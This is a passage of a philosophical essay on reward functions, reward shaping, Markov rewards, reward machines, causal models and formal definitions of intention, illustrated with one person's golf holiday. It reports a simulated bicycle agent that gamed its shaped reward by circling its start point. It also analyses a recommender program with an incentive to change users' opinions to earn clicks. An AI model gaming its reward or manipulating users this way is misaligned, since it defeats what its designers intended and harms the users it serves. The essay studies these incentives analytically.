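Aristotle's contrast between building a house and seeing closely parallels a difference in when rewards arrive. A house is of no use to its future owner until it has a roof, so a natural reward function gives 0 for each day of work and 100 on completion. Seeing is complete at every moment, so a natural reward function for it gives 1 per minute. Someone who stops halfway gets no reward for the house but half the full reward for seeing.

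Ackrill's point that the answer depends on how one describes the activity also applies to reward functions. If Ana wants to play golf, she might earn 1 point for each hole, whereas if she wants to play a round, she might earn 18 points on finishing the last hole and nothing before. Both reward functions give 18 points for a full round, but after four holes she has earned 4 points under the first and none under the second.

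The final reward of 18 goes entirely to the eighteenth hole. Under the division above, this makes the other seventeen holes causal means to reaching the eighteenth tee, even though Ana's golf is the same and only the timing of her reward has changed.

### Moving rewards without changing behaviour

Ana's behaviour can't always show which timing of rewards is right, because very different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose she practises a sonata on Friday and performs it on Saturday, with γ = 1. One reward function gives 0 for the practice and 10 for the performance, and another gives 6 and 4. Ana's best plan is the same under both, but the practice is purely a cause under the first and seems to be worth something in itself under the second.

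The general result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help a program learn faster. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the original reward. The optimal policies stay the same. In Ana's case, the potential is 6 once she has practised and 0 before that and after the weekend is over.

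| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Perform after practising | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Cancel after practising | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, sets out the proof. Under the best policy, the value of an action satisfies

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ maxₐ′ *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)].

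Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add γΦ(*s*′) inside the average and take it away again:

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ maxₐ′ (*Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))].

This is the same equation with the shaped reward in place of *R* and *Q*\* − Φ in place of *Q*\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the same. When γ = 1, the proof also requires an end state that every policy eventually reaches, where the potential is 0 and there are no further rewards.

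The last row of Ana's table is essential. If the designer gave her a reward of 6 for practising but no penalty for cancelling, she might do better to practise and then go to a party worth 5, for a total of 11, than to perform. Klassen quotes a real case in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who trains for a marathon and wants to beat the previous day's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to get faster, then slower, then faster again.

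Shaping can also turn a reward for what Aristotle calls a product into a reward for an activity. Suppose the original reward is 18 for finishing a round, and the potential is the number of holes Ana has played so far, falling to 0 when the round is over. After shaping, each of the first seventeen holes earns 1, and the last earns 18 − 17 = 1. Ana is now rewarded for each hole as she plays it and penalized for giving up early, but the best policies are the same.

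The division between *r* and *V* means little by itself, as an extreme case shows. Klassen notes that if the designer sets the potential of each state to its optimal value, the shaped value of every state is 0. *Q* then equals *r*, so the reward for an action already reflects everything the action will lead to. Booking, flying and playing golf all earn 0 because each is the best thing to do at the time, so the rewards no longer distinguish the flight from the golf. Any worse choice earns a negative reward equal to the loss.

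Abel and Ho compare shaping to putting an active sentence into the passive. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. They treat a reward function as the form of a goal, and a preference among policies as its meaning. On this view, whether the practice earns 0 or 6 affects only the form of the goal.

### What shaping cannot move

Shaping has limits, though, that matter for parts. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare shaping to gravity. The energy that gravity gives or takes on a walk depends only on the heights of the start and finish. Similarly, the total that shaping adds to a finite history depends only on its first state, its last state and, if γ is below 1, its length. Shaping therefore can't change the difference in return between two equally long histories that start and end in the same states.

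Suppose that a morning of golf and an idle morning both take Ana from Tuesday to Wednesday and leave every other fact the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the reward for each, whatever the potential. If the reward for golf was 10 higher than the reward for idleness before shaping, it is still 10 higher afterwards. Practice, however, changes the state, so shaping can move value to or from that change.

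The same point shows that the 6 in Ana's shaped rewards is for the change of state, not for practising, since *F* depends on the states before and after but not on the action. If a pill gave her the same command of the sonata by Saturday, taking it would also earn 6. If Ana cared about the evening at the keyboard itself, she would earn 6 for practising and 0 for the pill, and no potential could create or remove this gap. As with golf and the memory of golf, her behaviour can reveal the gap only if she can choose between practising and the pill.

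Different reward functions can still produce the same behaviour. Ana plays golf every morning whether her rewards for golf and idleness are 10 and 0 or 3 and 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what different kinds of evidence can reveal about a reward function, even with unlimited data. For each kind of evidence, they group together all the reward functions that would produce the same evidence. Nothing computed from that evidence can distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

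We can tell Ana's two reward functions apart by comparing histories, provided that some of the histories are unfinished. If we score her weekend only up to Friday night, practising is worth 0 under the performance-only rewards and 6 under the shared ones. If she could have gone to the cinema instead, for a reward of 5, the cinema would score higher than practising under the performance-only rewards but lower under the shared ones. Yet when Saturday is still to come, practising is the better choice under both.

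The question for Ana has to be how good the weekend has been so far. Asking what she would think if the concert were cancelled is different, because cancelling is a further step in the model. Under the shaped rewards, that step has a reward of −6, which brings the total back to 0. Even if she is asked about the weekend so far, an answer of 6 might reflect her pleasure at now being able to play the piece, which the pill would also have provided.

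### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories. They ask what such preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. In their setting a history can stop at any point, and the agent also has preferences among lotteries over histories. Their first four conditions are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. One is transitivity, which came up in Shah's argument, and the others are:

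- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Independence.** Mixing *A* and *B* with the same chance of *C* doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

These axioms guarantee a utility function *u* on histories such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. They are also enough to define a reward function. If *t* is the latest step and *h* is the history before it, the reward is the increase in utility, *r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* · *t*) − *u*(*h*). The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on the entire past, so the reward function need not be Markov, and an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute it.

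A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Write *t* · *A* for step *t* followed by a history drawn from lottery *A*. For every step *t* and all lotteries *A* and *B*, the agent must be indifferent between

- *t* · *A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *B*;
- *t* · *B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *A*.

The discount γ(*t*) can differ between kinds of step but must be between 0 and 1. When it is 1, the probabilities are equal. For example, suppose Ana has an even chance of a week of golf or a week of museums, and one of them will begin with a swim. Under the axiom, she must not care which one, so she can't like swimming more before golf than before museums, however much she likes it.

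The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward *r* and a discount γ such that

*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

with *u* = 0 for the empty history. One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. Let *A* be the history *h* and let *B* be the empty history. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

*u*(*t* · *h*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) = *u*(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)/(1 + γ(*t*)).

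Multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) and defining *r*(*t*) as *u*(*t*) gives the equation.

This definition determines how to divide the reward between Ana's practice and her performance, because the reward for a step is the utility of a history containing only that step. Bowling and colleagues also prove that *r* is unique apart from its scale, so rewards of 0 and 10 can't represent the same preferences as 6 and 4. The theorem thus gives a precise meaning to an action's worth apart from what follows it.

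The precision of Bowling and colleagues' account of goals depends on a very large set of preferences. They define goals without reference to any environment, so an agent has to rank even histories that no environment could produce, such as finishing breakfast at home and playing golf in a distant city a moment later. Savage's theory has a similar problem because it requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform.

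### A whole worth more than its parts

The fifth axiom rules out a common kind of end. Suppose that Ana cares about playing a full round. The front nine followed by the back nine is worth 10 to her, but either nine by itself is worth 0. Write *f* for the front nine and *b* for the back nine. If a Markov reward represented her preferences, then

*u*(*f* · *b*) = *r*(*f*) + γ(*f*) *u*(*b*) = 0 + γ(*f*) × 0 = 0.

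But *u*(*f* · *b*) is 10, so no Markov reward represents them at any discount. The same proof applies to any whole that has value when its two parts have none, such as a joke with a set-up and a punchline.

The discount can help a little if the parts have value by themselves. But if each nine is worth 2 and the round is worth 10, the equation requires γ(*f*) = 4, which the axiom doesn't allow. Even if it did, a dinner straight after the front nine would also be worth four times as much as usual. Wholes that are worth less than the sum of their parts are easier to represent. If a second round of golf adds only half as much as the first, the modeller can set γ to 0.5 for golf, but this also halves the value of a dinner that follows it.

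Bowling and colleagues relate their axiom to Memorylessness, a simpler condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022). Under this condition, *A* is at least as good as *B* if and only if *t* · *A* is at least as good as *t* · *B*. Ana's preferences violate this condition too. The back nine by itself is no better than nothing, but after the front nine it is much better than nothing. Moore's wholes, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts, often violate the condition as well, because what one part adds depends on whether the others are present.

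*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem on its own terms but argues that it doesn't cover open-ended evolution, which is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. The paper describes an organism's terminal goal as its own persistence, and lists regulating temperature and acidity among the instrumental goals that serve it. Regulating temperature could equally be described as part of persisting, so the classification raises the same question as Ana's golf.

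*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead makes preferences depend on the past. Its agent ranks pairs of one summary of the past and one plan, and a rule updates the summary after every step. Under its consistency axiom, if one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, given the updated summary, it is also at least as good now. Ana's preferences about the two nines can satisfy this axiom, because the summary can include whether she has played the front nine.

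### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had already found goals that Markov rewards can't express, by looking at policies instead of axioms. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

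In one example, Bob's task is to always move in the same direction on a grid. He can pick any of the four directions, so four policies are acceptable. But the state is only Bob's position, so the reward for moving north from a given square can't depend on whether he arrived from the south or the east. No Markov reward ranks these four policies above all others.

The other main example resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". There are two states and two actions, and Bob must choose a different action in each state. Suppose Ana has two evenings in Faro, can eat at either a fish restaurant or a grill each evening, and wants variety. Fish on Thursday and grill on Friday is acceptable, as is the reverse, but the other two plans are not. If both acceptable plans are optimal, then either restaurant is an optimal choice on each evening. An agent that makes an optimal choice in every state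 has an optimal policy, so eating fish twice is also optimal. No reward for individual dinners can therefore express a wish for variety, which is a property of the two dinners together.

Whether a Markov reward can express a task also depends on the standard for success. Suppose Ana wants fish at least once, so that three of the four plans are acceptable. No Markov reward makes exactly these three optimal. But a reward of 1 for each fish dinner ranks all three above two visits to the grill, which is enough if she doesn't mind that it also ranks two fish dinners above one. If the task is only to follow a single policy, the designer can reward whatever that policy does, much as in Shah's utility function for any behaviour.

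Bowling and colleagues argue that the exclusive-or task violates their fifth axiom. Eating fish on Thursday makes the grill the better choice on Friday, and eating at the grill on Thursday makes fish the better choice, so the ranking of Friday's options depends on Thursday's dinner. They are less convinced by another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' account nobody should prefer one to the other.

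To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes a set of acceptable policies and finds a suitable reward function if one exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state on average, expresses the task as linear inequalities on the rewards, and solves them in polynomial time. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, using small environments, usually with four states and three actions, which allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies.

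In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random tasks are also a poor sample of people's goals, since nobody wants an arbitrary collection of policies. But the experiment does show that tasks can be inexpressible even when they weren't constructed to be.

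Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study kinds of task that people plausibly do want. They require a reward function to rank all policies as the task does, because an agent in a complex environment may never find the best policy. Suppose Ana has one reward for golf and another for music, and judges a plan by whichever reward has the lower expected total. A single Markov reward can express a combination of rewards only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, and Ana's rule, which favors balance, usually isn't. What she should do today may depend on how much golf and music she has already had, as with the restaurants.

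### Adding memory to the state

The obvious fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If Ana's state records whether she has played the front nine, a Markov reward function can assign 10 to playing the back nine when she has, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, if her state on Friday evening records where she ate on Thursday, the function can reward eating somewhere different.

The repaired model ranks every history correctly but divides the reward oddly. To match Ana's preferences over unfinished histories, it must set each reward equal to the increase in utility at that step. The front nine and the back nine are each worth 0 alone, so whichever she plays second gets all 10 for completing the round.

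In the equation for *Q*, the front nine now looks exactly like a free flight, even though it is half of what Ana wanted. It earns no reward, and all its value comes from leading to a state in which something else does. A designer could use shaping to give a reward of 5 for each nine, but nine holes alone would then have a value of 5 in the model, which they don't have for Ana. The memory is also a record fact, like "Ana has played golf" in a planning model. Rewarding state-action pairs made record facts unnecessary for a single action with its own value, but they are needed again when the value belongs to a whole made up of several actions.

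Reward machines are a standard way to add such memory. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced them in 2018. A reward machine has a finite number of states of its own and moves between them when certain events occur in the environment. Each move can produce a reward. A machine for Ana's round needs only two rules.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Ana plays the front nine | Half played | 0 |
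| Half played | Ana plays the back nine | Finished | 10 |

A reward machine stays in its current state and gives no reward unless a specified event occurs. As *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains, the machine runs alongside the environment. If the learner treats the environment's state and the machine's state as one state, the reward becomes Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that standard learning algorithms will then work. In its running example, a mining task, the final reward is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum.

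Ng, Harada and Russell had combined memory with shaping long before. In one of their experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the state included the flags collected so far. The potential after *n* flags was −(5 − *n* − 0.5)*t*/5, where *t* was the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag therefore raised the potential by *t*/5, so the agent received credit for each flag even though only completing the whole task mattered.

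A reward machine can express any requirement that needs a fixed amount of memory. In an example from *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), an agent must collect key A before key B and then go to a door, so the reward depends on the order of events rather than the final state. But an ordinary reward machine can't count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that these machines are typically restricted to regular languages, and replaces them with a more powerful version that can count. STRIPS with conditional effects is also restricted to regular languages, while task networks can go beyond them.

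More memory lets a model express more complicated wholes, but the model still doesn't identify them as wholes. If the events in Ana's machine were "Ana books a flight" and "Ana flies to Faro", the table would have the same form and numbers. A reader would have to know what golf and flights are to see that the original machine describes parts of a round of golf and the new one describes a preparation followed by a journey.

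### What Ana could have done

Some parts of an end don't appear in the history. On holiday, Ana may want to be free to go home whenever she likes, even if she has no intention of going. A week in which she couldn't leave would be less of a holiday. Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal" because they concern what is possible, and their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the start state. Two weeks could contain exactly the same events, with a ferry running every day in one and no ferry in the other, so no memory of Ana's actions would distinguish them.

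Skalse and Abate represent such tasks with a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *τ*), where *τ* is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Ana might lose 1 whenever she enters a state from which *τ* gives her no route home. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function, without *τ*, ranks policies in the same way. The designer can list the states from which Ana can't get home and penalise each of them. But if the dependence on *τ* makes a real difference, no single ordinary reward function works in every environment.

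They consider the list a poor substitute because making it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, while the point of reinforcement learning is to specify a task for an agent that doesn't yet have that knowledge. If the environment is known and fixed, the list works just as well in practice, although it doesn't preserve the definition. If the ferry company changes its timetable, the old list will penalise the wrong states, whereas *R*(*s*, *a*, *τ*) will adjust, because it depends on what would happen if Ana tried to leave.

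## Causal models and the difference between a part and a cause

Whether Ana could go home early depends on what would happen if she tried, even if she never does. A modeller can answer such questions with a structural causal model by changing a variable directly and working out what else would change. These models also let us separate parts from causes more precisely, because we can ask whether someone could change Ana's golf without changing whether she has a good holiday.

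### Setting variables by hand

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. Suppose that *B* is 1 if Ana books a flight and 0 if she doesn't, and that *S* and *F* record in the same way whether the airline is on strike and whether Ana is in Faro in July. One equation might be

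*F* = *B* × (1 − *S*).

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition of an intervention, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To set *F* to 1, the modeller replaces the equation for *F* with *F* = 1 and leaves all the other equations alone. In the story, this could mean that a friend flies Ana to Faro in a private plane. She would then be there without a booking, because the intervention doesn't change *B*. If the modeller sets *B* instead, *F* changes too, unless there is a strike. The equation therefore has a direction, since booking affects whether Ana is in Faro but being there doesn't affect whether she booked.

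The modeller may also set several variables at once, in any combination. This is harmless for bookings and strikes, but it allows impossible combinations if the model includes both a whole and its parts. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of cholesterol. In a simple version, a patient's total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A standard model lets the modeller set LDL to 120 milligrams per decilitre, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. But 120 and 70 make 190, so no drug or diet could produce all three values.

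Writing the sum as an ordinary equation doesn't help, because an intervention that set the total to 180 would delete the equation and leave the parts at 120 and 70, which add up to 190. Beckers and his co-authors point out that the same problem arises with weight in pounds and in kilograms, two coordinate systems for the same point, and the temperature of a gas and the speeds of its molecules.

### Models with constraints

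They solve this by adding a set of allowed states to the model's variables and equations. Each state gives a value to every variable, and a solution must satisfy the equations and belong to the set. For cholesterol, the set contains only states in which the parts add up to the total. The total no longer needs an equation, because this constraint and the values of the parts determine it.

Interventions now need more care, as Beckers and colleagues show with a model that has variables for temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. An equation sets the Celsius variable to 35, the constraint makes the Fahrenheit variable 95, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. If someone sets the Celsius variable to 40, the Fahrenheit variable becomes 104 and the patient gets heatstroke. But if someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35. The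 constraint rules out that combination, so the model has no solution. Every statement about what would happen to the patient is then true, because there is no solution in which it could be false.

To avoid this, the modeller can disconnect the Celsius variable, which removes its equation without giving the variable a new value. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 then forces the Celsius variable to 40, and heatstroke follows.

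In the cholesterol example, the effect on the patient's health depends on what the modeller disconnects. The full model has three kinds of cholesterol, including LDL, which promotes plaque in the arteries, and HDL, which helps to clear it. Suppose someone raises the total by 20. If the modeller disconnects only LDL, all 20 go to LDL and plaque increases, whereas if she disconnects only HDL, plaque decreases. If she disconnects all three kinds, they can take any values that add up to the new total. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous, since "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify what to do to the parts.

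Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, had already proposed a related kind of model for systems that settle into an equilibrium. Each of their constraints comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. Their models have no disconnect operation, but they can represent constraints that only some interventions break. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, proved that a simpler kind of model is equally expressive. It has no equations and gives only the possible outcomes of each allowed intervention. The modeller may leave out an intervention because it is meaningless or because nobody could carry it out, and the model doesn't record which reason applied.

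### A test for means

Constraints suggest a test for whether a means is causal or constitutive. If the action and the end can be set independently, any link between them is causal. If the definition of the end rules out some combinations of the two, the link is constitutive.

Here is Ana's holiday with both kinds of link.

| Variable | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Booked | Ana's choice |
| In Faro | Equation: she booked and there is no strike |
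| Golf | Equation: she is in Faro and the course is dry |
| Dinner | Equation: she is in Faro |
| Ill | Equation: she has dinner and the clams are bad |
| Good holiday | Constraint: golf and dinner, and not ill |

The constraint is the same rule that defined "good holiday" as a derived fact in the planning model. Ana can book and still not have a good holiday, because of a strike. She can have a good holiday without booking, because of her friend's plane. She can also play golf and not have a good holiday, because of the clams. But the constraint rules out a good holiday without golf, so golf is a constitutive means and booking is a causal one.

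The test works in two cases where the earlier check (whether the action can succeed without the end following) failed. Golf doesn't guarantee a good holiday, but it counts as part of one because a single forbidden combination of values is enough. If airlines never cancelled flights, booking would still be a cause, because the modeller could set "booked" to 1 and "in Faro" to 0.

Substitutes make a part harder to tell from a cause. Suppose tennis would do as well as golf. Ana can then have a good holiday without golf by playing tennis, and she can still play golf and not have a good holiday. All four combinations of golf and a good holiday are possible, just as they are for the booking. We can still tell the two apart by holding the other terms of the definition fixed. If Ana has dinner, stays well and doesn't play tennis, then by definition she has a good holiday if and only if she plays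 golf. No way of fixing the other terms makes this true of the booking, because bookings aren't in the definition.

More generally, an action *A* is constitutive of an end *E* if, for some setting *w* of the other terms, the definition allows different values of *E* when *A* = 1 than when *A* = 0. The other terms must not include anything the action helps to make up. If the model defined an "active afternoon" as golf or tennis, holding that term fixed would hide golf's contribution.

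When tennis is available, an intervention that sets "good holiday" to 1 could mean a week with golf or a week with tennis. This makes it ambiguous, like an intervention that raises total cholesterol.

Constraints also help with actions that are both parts and causes, such as Ana's piano practice. Let *P* be 1 if she practises on Tuesday and *Q* be 1 if she plays well on Saturday. An equation makes *Q* equal to *P*, and a constraint defines the amount of music in her week as

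*M* = *P* + *Q*.

Practising gives her a value of 2. A pill that gave her the same command of the sonata would set *P* to 0 and *Q* to 1, for a value of 1. Practising therefore contributes 1 as a part, which is lost with the pill, and 1 as a cause, which the pill also provides. Reward functions could divide the practice's value only by when the rewards arrived.

### Harder cases

This test relies heavily on whether a constraint holds by definition, but the set of allowed states doesn't show that. In a sealed container of fixed volume, nobody can set the pressure and temperature of an ideal gas independently. Blom and colleagues represent this law of nature as a constraint that holds under every intervention. They use the same form for an arithmetic constraint on a salad dressing, where the proportion of oil is the amount of oil divided by the total of oil and vinegar.

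Moore's question about different laws of nature would separate the two, but only if it makes sense to set variables to physically impossible values. *Dependence Relations in General Relativity* (2019) discusses whether it does. One view is that being a cause is closely tied to how one would manipulate the cause, so causal claims are obscure when the manipulation is impossible. A possible reply is that the variables only have to be apt for modelling the situation. A modeller who accepts this reply can allow states that violate the gas law while still excluding proportions that don't sum to one, but she has to know which kind of constraint each one is before she builds the model.

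The wording of an action can also mislead. Nobody counts as having flown to Faro without arriving there, so the test classes the flight as constitutive of the arrival. If the modeller describes the action as boarding the 9.40 plane, the link is causal again, because the plane can turn back over Lisbon. Any action whose name includes its result has this problem. For example, killing someone entails that they die, although the killer does it by causing the death.

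Some definitional links don't involve parts. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit can't vary independently, but neither is part of the other. A holiday requires working weeks to take time off from, so the test gives the same wrong result for holidays and working weeks as Moore's did. Similarly, nobody can make it true that Ana has played golf if she never has. Planning models treat the fact that she has played as an effect of playing, whereas here it follows by definition. On both accounts, the golf isn't part of that fact.

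A constraint doesn't identify the whole either. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) explains that the constraint *X*₁ − *X*₂ = 0 doesn't by itself show which variable affects the other. Likewise, "the total is the sum of its kinds" and "LDL is the total minus the other kinds" allow the same states. The lack of an equation also doesn't identify the whole. In the cholesterol model, the total is the only variable in the sum without its own equation, but the Fahrenheit variable lacks one too.

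*Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) rejects the idea that variables can constitute other variables. It treats such a relation as a trivial restatement, *a* = (*b*, *c*), which adds no dependency, and reserves "constitution" for what makes up a causal mechanism. The restatement does add no dependency, but leaving it out would change the model. The model would then allow a good holiday with no golf, and an intervention on the holiday would not be ambiguous.

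### Adding decisions and utilities

So far the model describes Ana's holiday but not her goal. An influence diagram adds the agent's decision and a utility that the agent tries to maximise. Arrows show which variables depend directly on which. Everitt and colleagues combine these diagrams with structural causal models to study which parts of the world an agent has reason to control.

One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect the clicks. The program may therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, although its designers would rather it didn't. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. To find out whether there is one on a variable *X*, take an optimal policy and work out the expected utility. Then give *X* the value it would have had under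 some other decision *d*, while the decision affects everything else as before. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility:

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it has a path of arrows from the decision through *X* to a utility. The word "instrumental" is broader here than in philosophy, because the program's incentive to control clicks counts as instrumental even though clicks are its utility.

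Suppose Ana can play golf, take a pill or do nothing. She gets 6 for golf and 4 for being rested.

| Choice | Golf | Rested | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play golf | yes | yes | 10 |
| Take the pill | no | yes | 4 |
| Do nothing | no | no | 0 |

If the modeller draws "golf" and "rested" as separate variables, a path runs through each from Ana's choice to her utility. Her utility falls from 10 to 4 if she is rested but doesn't play golf, and to 6 if she plays golf but isn't rested. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on both variables, and golf looks like another useful result of her choice.

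Now suppose the modeller draws no variable for golf. An arrow straight from Ana's choice to her utility carries the 6 points, while the other 4 still go through "rested". Every choice has the same utility as before, but there is no longer an incentive to control golf, because golf isn't a variable.

The second diagram does not reliably separate constitutive value (the direct arrow) from causal value (the path through "rested"), because a direct arrow only means that the modeller has drawn nothing in between. If she leaves out "rested", the direct arrow carries all 10 points, including those for the effect of the golf.

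Adding "good holiday" as a variable causes a different problem. A standard influence diagram has equations but no constraints, so the definition of a good holiday becomes an equation. To check for an incentive, the modeller has to work out what Ana's utility would be if the holiday were bad while the golf, the dinner and her health stayed the same. The formula gives a number for this case, although the definition of a good holiday rules it out.

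### What an agent intends

Several researchers have used causal models to define intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) separates intending an action from intending its outcomes. An agent intends an action if she had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. She intends to affect a set of variables if some alternative would be at least as good once those variables were fixed at the values her action would give them. The set must be minimal, so that it excludes side effects.

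In their example of the second definition, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, and Sibella will be at the same table. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella's fate were already settled, so he doesn't intend hers. Suppose instead that each death is worth 50 to him. He would then plant the bomb even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so the definition has to consider the two deaths together to count both as intended.

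The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller compares. If the alternative is doing nothing, Ana intends both golf and rest, because doing nothing would be as good as playing only if it gave her both. If the pill is among the alternatives, she intends only the golf, since the pill would also leave her rested. This seems sensible, but the calculation requires "golf" to be true while Ana takes the pill instead of playing, so it treats golf as an outcome that another choice could produce.

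Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop the approach further in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome can include outcomes that the agent can't influence. For example, a user might fall asleep with a video app running, the best possible result for an algorithm that maximises viewing time. Under the older definition, this is the only case in which the algorithm intends the user to watch, even though its choice makes no difference here. Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular circumstances. They prove that on their definition, an agent who intentionally causes an outcome must believe that her decision is a cause of it. An intended outcome must also lie on a path from decision to utility, as with control incentives.

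The test is natural for causal means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, because if either step were guaranteed, the robot could skip it. Ana would likewise skip the booking if someone guaranteed her a seat on the plane. But a guarantee that she will play golf on Tuesday doesn't let her skip the golf, because it just means that she will be playing.

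Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first definition doesn't have this difficulty, because it applies to the action itself. It fits an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the proper object of an intention is something one can do. "I intend to walk home" is hard to restate as an intention that some state of affairs holds. "I intend that I will have walked home", for example, suggests that the speaker doesn't care about doing any walking now. However, from the first definition we can only determine that Ana intends to play golf, not whether she plays it as part of her holiday.

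### The closeness problem

These definitions run into an old difficulty in ethics. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a serious harm can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. A tactical bomber who foresees that civilians will die near a military target may be justified, while a terror bomber who kills them to break the enemy's morale is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the "problem of closeness", which arises when a harm is so close to the agent's means that it is unclear whether she intends it. The terror bomber might claim to intend only that the civilians seem dead until the war ends. Chyrowicz, in *Niebezpieczne związki* (2023), traces the problem to Philippa Foot's article *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

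In a milder case, Ana's golf club votes by a show of hands on whether to expel her friend Rui, and she raises her hand to please the chairman, who is watching. His approval is worth 5 to her and having voted against Rui is worth −2, so raising her hand is worth 3 and keeping it down is worth 0. On Ward and colleagues' definition, she intends to win his approval, because if she were guaranteed it with her hand down, keeping it down would be worth 5 and she would do that instead. She does not intend to vote against Rui, because if that vote were guaranteed with her hand down, keeping it down would be worth −2 and she would still raise it.

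In the paper's example of a side effect, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. The definition treats Ana's vote the same way as the car's destruction. But the car is separate from the fire that destroys it, whereas raising a hand in that meeting is voting. The definition gets its result only by using a case in which Ana votes with her hand down, which the club's rules exclude. If the modeller adds the rules as a constraint, that case has no solution and the definition gives no answer.

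FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that a harm is too close to the intended means to count as a mere side effect if its relation to those means is constitutive rather than causal. The independence test could then supply what the formal definitions lack. Ana's vote would be too close to her raised hand, but Alice's car would not be too close to Bob's fire.

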